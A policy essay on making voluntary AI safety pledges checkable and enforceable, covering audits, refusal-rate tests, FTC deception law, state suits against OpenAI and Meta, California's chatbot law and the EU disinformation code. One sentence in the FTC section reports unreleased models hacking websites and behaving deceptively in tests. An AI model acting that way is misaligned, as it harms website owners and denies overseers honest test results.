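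Legislators can use the standard too. People who spoke to Transformer valued the White House commitments partly as prototypes that let policymakers see how a rule might work. A company that has already built a safeguard, such as parental alerts, will also struggle to convince a legislature that it isn't technically feasible. JCOTS concludes that voluntary commitments by social media companies have been largely ineffective, but it cites the chatbot companies' voluntary safeguards as evidence that such measures are feasible.

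That argument fails if legislators treat the pledge as a reason to delay legislation. The English health secretary promised that the Responsibility Deal would bring more progress, "more quickly, with less cost than legislation". Six health organisations, including the British Medical Association, withdrew their support before the launch because they feared the deal would put the industry's interests ahead of public health, a fear the evaluators' evidence supports.

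## Writing a pledge that can be verified and enforced

On 29 September 2026, leaders of six technology companies signed a pledge at the White House that included an outside audit. None of the pledges on child safety, elections or self-harm had included one. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", to have an "independent external auditor" assess whether the controls work, and to have a committee of each company's board evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). President Trump called the pledge "morally binding". The White House announced no way of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

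That pledge is mostly about keeping powerful models under control, so it does little about the three harms discussed here. But it shows that large developers will accept an audit in principle. The audit's usefulness depends on who picks the auditor, what the auditor may see, what counts as failing, and who can read the results.

### Products, dates and measurements

A pledge should list the products it covers and include a rule for new ones. The simplest rule is to cover every new consumer product from launch unless the company announces an exception beforehand. Under that rule, parents would have known from the start whether OpenAI's alerts about eating disorders applied to Codex. Each measure also needs a start date, and the pledge needs a date on which signatories must renew it or publicly end it. The elections accord had an end date but no renewal date, so it lapsed before the next American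 national election without anyone having to explain why.

The Brennan Center says that because the accord had no agreed metrics, company reports varied so much that outsiders often couldn't judge them. Drafters should define what companies will count, and out of what total, before the counting starts. If Civitai and Invoke had agreed on what a "report of AI-generated CSAM" was, readers could have compared their figures.

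### Reports and access for testers

The accord did not require companies to report, so they could gain goodwill by signing without accounting for what they did next. A better pledge sets a due date and a common format for reports, and treats a missing report as a breach. Stability AI's version of the Safety by Design principles, *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, partly meets this standard by committing the company to publish transparency reports "annually as of 2025". Anyone can check whether a report exists for a given year, but that sentence doesn't specify what the report must contain.

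Testers need permission to open accounts with invented ages, because a company could otherwise close those accounts for breaking its rules. They also need to know about any condition that affects a result, such as how many hours must pass before a newly linked account can send alerts. A company can promise this permission and information at almost no cost.

Testing for abuse images is harder to arrange because no company can exempt a tester from criminal law. Thorn argues that outside assessments find problems that internal teams miss, and wants governments and companies to set up partnerships in which such testing is lawful. A signatory can at least promise to submit its models for testing once a government has authorised testers, and to publish the results.

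### Who pays the auditor

Auditors hired by the companies they audit have a reason to be lenient if they want to be rehired. The Brennan Center proposes that signatories pay into a common fund and that a board of independent experts from universities and civil society supervise the auditors. A company could not then reward its auditor for leniency or dismiss it for being strict.

The proposal leaves some details to the drafters. If the signatories appoint the board, they regain much of the influence they gave up, so universities or charities should nominate the members. Companies could also stop paying after a bad result, but requiring payment several years in advance would prevent this. Each company's share of the cost should depend on its revenue. If audits of the eleven Safety by Design signatories cost $2 million a year, equal shares would be about $182,000 each, which Google could easily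 afford but a small company like Invoke might not.

The Brennan Center also wants civil society groups, which were not participants in the elections accord, to help write future accords and regularly evaluate the signatories. These groups would probably have objected to phrases such as "exploring pathways". But they have interests of their own, so a group that drafts a pledge, or sells software for meeting it, should not be the only one to evaluate the companies.

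### Complaints and breaches

Someone who finds a failure needs to know where to send the evidence and when to expect an answer. A pledge could give the company 30 days to reply, let the complainant appeal to the auditor, and require the company to publish the number of complaints and how each one ended. The auditor could also have settled the dispute between OpenAI and the Youth AI Safety Institute over how long the test accounts had been linked by checking OpenAI's records, which contain the answer.

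Penalties should start small and escalate. The first could be a public notice with a deadline for fixing the problem, followed by suspension from the list of signatories and then expulsion. These penalties cost little money, but companies that joined for good publicity will want to avoid them. They work only if someone is willing to impose them, and the American chemical industry's association had never expelled a member for failing to comply with its programme. The audit board should decide on expulsions, because the other signatories may be reluctant to expel a company for fear of being next.

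A company must also be free to leave a voluntary pledge, but the drafters can require it to give 90 days' public notice and list the safeguards that will end, so that parents who rely on them have time to react.

### Thorn's draft standard for child safety

Drafters don't have to write every technical requirement themselves. Thorn led the effort to set up a working group at the IEEE, the engineering association whose standards include Wi-Fi, to turn Safety by Design into a formal document. The IEEE approved the project on 21 March 2024. The document covers the development, deployment and maintenance of models that generate text, images, video and audio, whether or not the developer lets people download them.

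In September 2025 the working group voted to send its draft to ballot, where a wider group of voters approves it or asks for changes. The IEEE's project page still listed the project as active that November, and it is unclear whether the draft has since passed.

The document will be an IEEE "recommended practice", which describes what an organisation should do rather than what it must do. Companies can ignore it, but a pledge can require signatories to follow numbered parts of it, a customer can write those parts into a contract, and a legislature can copy them into a law. Thorn also contributed to the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, and lists as one of its successes there a requirement that companies document how they remove CSAM from training data.

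### A vague clause rewritten

One of the commitments on Stability AI's list reads, in full, "Maintain the quality of our mitigations." It gives no date, measure of quality or list of mitigations, so a company could let a filter get worse for a year and still believe it was keeping this promise.

A checkable version has to deal with one mitigation at a time. For the safeguard against "nudifying" photographs, it might read:

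> From 1 March 2027, we will test every image and video model we offer to the public, before its release and then every three months. For each test, an outside laboratory will write 500 new requests to undress photographs of adults who have agreed to take part, and 500 ordinary photo-editing requests. Within 30 days of each test, we will publish how many requests of each kind the model refused. If a model refuses fewer than 475 of the 500 undressing requests, we will withhold it or switch off its photo editing until it passes a new test.

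The threshold of 475 out of 500, or 95%, allows for chance. A model that refuses 98% of such requests would miss about ten in a test of 500. It would fail only if it missed at least 26, which would happen less than once in 10,000 tests. A model that refuses only 90% would almost never pass. The ordinary requests show whether the company reached its score by making the model refuse everything. Because the laboratory writes new requests each time, the company can't pass just by blocking the old ones.

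The test in the new clause, like Reuters' test of Grok, uses only adults, so a good score does not prove that the model protects children. A developer like Stability AI also can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so its most important test is the one before release. The clause covers far less than the general sentence it replaces, so the company would need similar clauses for hash matching, classifiers and user reports, and should keep the general sentence as a statement of its aim.

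### Objections to stricter pledges

Small companies will object to the cost. Civitai has said that it lacks the hardware to test every model people upload. A shared fund and free common test sets would help, but exempting every small company would be a mistake. Civitai has far fewer employees than Google but hosts many of the models that offenders adapt. The duties should depend on what a product can do and how many people can reach it, with longer deadlines for companies with few staff.

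Publishing failure rates could also help offenders by showing them which generator to try first. Security researchers face the same problem with software flaws, and commonly give the developer time to fix a flaw before announcing it. A pledge could similarly give companies, say, 30 days to fix failures before publication. Keeping the rates secret forever would protect few people, since offenders already compare tools on dark-web forums.

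The most serious objection to an enforceable pledge is that fewer companies will sign it, and critics will have no promise to hold the others to. But the public would learn more from a short list of companies that accept audits than from a long list that mixes careful companies with careless ones. Drafters can also let a company sign only some clauses, provided the public list shows which ones it refused.

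### When a broken promise is a deceptive practice

A pledge can have legal consequences even if its text provides for none. US federal law prohibits deceptive practices in commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces that ban. Under the FTC's policy statement of 1983, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. The company made a claim, left something out or did something that is likely to mislead consumers.
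2. The consumers it is likely to mislead are behaving reasonably. If the company aimed the claim at a particular group, such as parents, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.
3. The claim is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people choose or do. The FTC presumes that claims about health and safety are material.

The agency doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or that anyone suffered harm.

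The test works better for claims about the present than for promises about the future. A company that says "Our system alerts parents" has made a false claim if the system doesn't. If the company says "We will build an alert system", means it and then fails, the promise was not necessarily deceptive, but the company still can't advertise the system as if it existed.

An industry pledge can count as a statement to consumers if the company tells consumers about it. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle an FTC case over its tracking of people who used Apple's Safari browser. The FTC alleged, among other things, that Google had advertised its membership of an advertising industry group whose code required openness about data collection, and had not followed that code. Google did not admit liability and no court ruled on the question, but the case shows that the FTC was willing to make the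 argument.

The three conditions apply with very different force to the pledges on AI:

| Condition | Elections accord | Safety by Design | OpenAI's alerts to parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to mislead | Hard to show, because "seeking to detect" is true of almost any effort | Possible for firm promises, such as removing CSAM from training data | Yes, if alerts usually fail to arrive |
| Reasonable reader | Few voters have heard of it | Few parents have read it, though companies announced it on their websites | Parents are the intended readers |
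| Material | Doubtful, since few people choose a platform for its election policy | Presumed, because it concerns safety | Presumed, and a parent may allow ChatGPT because of it |

A company's promise about its own product is therefore much easier to enforce than a pledge it shares with others. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It normally obtains an order that forbids further deception, and a company that violates the order can face heavy penalties. Google's 2012 payment was large because the company was already under such an order.

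### The FTC's 2026 investigation

The FTC opened an investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the investigation concerns possible violations of consumer protection law and followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests.

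On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. According to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, the agency said it had made similar demands of people at other, unnamed AI companies. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models. These demands are meant to gather evidence and do not accuse either company of breaking the law. By early December the FTC did not appear to have brought a case against either.

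In its investigation, the FTC asked the companies for marketing materials as well as records of safeguards, so its lawyers will be able to compare what the companies told the public with what their staff knew, which no outside tester has been able to do. The investigation is not mainly about children, elections or self-harm.

### State lawsuits over safety claims

American states have gone further than the FTC, using their own laws against deceptive practices, which often carry penalties for a first violation. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements about children's safety online, and the company faced $375 million in civil penalties (Jurist, *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law*, 2026). The jury found thousands of violations, each of which added to the total, and Meta said it would appeal (Fortune, 2026).

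Florida brought a similar case against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by citing OpenAI's web page on parental controls and responds, "Not so." It alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT to families as safe for teenagers. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the suit has ten counts, including negligence, and cites the death of Adam Raine.

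Eight more states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT coaches people to harm themselves and that OpenAI misled the public into thinking it tests the product adequately. OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) says the allegations may all predate ChatGPT for Teens, so the courts may never rule on whether the newer safeguards work as OpenAI promised.

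OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In a negligence case, a family suing the company can use a pledge to argue that it knew about the danger and considered a safeguard feasible, while the company can present the same safeguard as proof that it took care.

These cases may also make companies more cautious about what they promise. By July 2026, a month after Florida sued, OpenAI had weakened the wording of its promise to alert parents. The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit caused the change, but a lawyer who reads Florida's complaint would probably advise shorter and vaguer promises. A law that requires certain safeguards avoids this problem because it applies regardless of what a company promises.

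A settlement can also turn promises into obligations. In August 2026 Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement With 48 States Over Child-Safety Claims* reported that Meta pays the full amount only if TikTok and YouTube make similar concessions. That condition gives the states a financial reason to pursue Meta's competitors, which addresses the common complaint that companies lose users to less careful competitors.

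### California's law on companion chatbots

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires some of what companies had promised voluntarily. It applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It exempts bots used only for customer service. A general assistant such as ChatGPT could fall within the definition, depending on how courts read "social needs".

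An operator may not let a companion chatbot talk with users unless the operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring people at risk to a crisis service. The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and are not talking to a human. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

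From 1 July 2027 operators must also report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. Each report has to include:

- the number of times the operator referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year;
- its protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts among users;
- its protocols for stopping the chatbot from encouraging suicidal thoughts or acts.

The reports must not identify users, and the office will publish the data. This is better than self-reports that companies can skip. But the law requires companies to report only the number of referrals, not the number of conversations that needed one, so the reports will have the same weakness as OpenAI's answer to the Youth AI Safety Institute. Companies could fix this by pledging to publish both numbers.

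### Europe's code on disinformation

The European Union has brought a voluntary code into law. Its Code of Practice on Disinformation began in 2018, and the signatories strengthened it in 2022. It covers similar matters to the elections accord, including political advertising, fake accounts, malicious deepfakes and support for fact-checkers. Unlike the accord, it has had regular reporting from the start. Large platforms report every six months and other signatories once a year.

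A commitment to report did not guarantee a good report. The EU criticised Twitter's first report under the revised code as "short of data". The company, now called X, left the code in May 2023, according to The Verge. TrustLab, a firm that measured disinformation on the platforms, still included X in its study later that year. A company that stops reporting on itself can't as easily stop outsiders from measuring what it shows the public.

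Several bodies have evaluated the platforms that stayed in the EU code. EDMO's *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), from a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, assessed what Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok reported for the first half of 2024. EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), from an association of fact-checking organisations, covered the second half of the year and found that platforms still did not fully comply. Fact-checkers have a stake in the result because the code commits platforms to support their work.

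On 1 July 2025, the Code of Practice on Disinformation became a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part* reported that all the major platforms except X had agreed to this. The DSA requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce the serious risks their services create. According to the European Commission, the code is now a benchmark for judging whether they have done so. Breaking a commitment is not automatically illegal, but it can count as evidence that a platform has broken the DSA, for which the maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

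The code now has 43 commitments, and an independent auditor must check each very large signatory's compliance every year (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2025). Under the DSA, each platform chooses and pays its own auditor. To limit the resulting conflict of interest, the law forbids fees that depend on the audit's result and requires a change of auditor after ten years. Paying auditors from a pooled fund would be stricter. It is not yet clear what the first audits of the code have found.

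Companies cut back their promises just before the audits began. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* reports that platforms reduced their commitments by 31% in early 2025, with major cuts in fact-checking, political advertising transparency and support for researchers. Every platform dropped Commitment 27, on giving researchers access to data, according to a later report on disinfocode.eu, the code's website.

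These cuts are the best evidence for the objection that companies will avoid pledges with consequences, but the loss was probably smaller than they suggest. The EFCSN says that some platforms had ignored the abandoned commitments for years. If so, those platforms' users lost no protection when the commitments were dropped. The DSA also has its own rules on researchers' access to data, which still bind the platforms that dropped Commitment 27. The prospect of audits was also not the only pressure on the platforms. In January 2025 Meta was ending its fact-checking programme in the United States too, where it faced no such audit.

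EU DisinfoLab (2026), a research group in Brussels, doubts that a voluntary code can fix problems caused by the platforms' business models, and thinks the code risked wasting effort needed to enforce the DSA. That criticism applies most to the commitments that companies can still drop. Any signatory may leave the code, and the EFCSN complains that platforms that have abandoned parts of it still present themselves as signatories. Drafters of an AI pledge could prevent this by requiring companies to accept a small core of commitments, such as annual reports and access for testers, before they can call themselves signatories.
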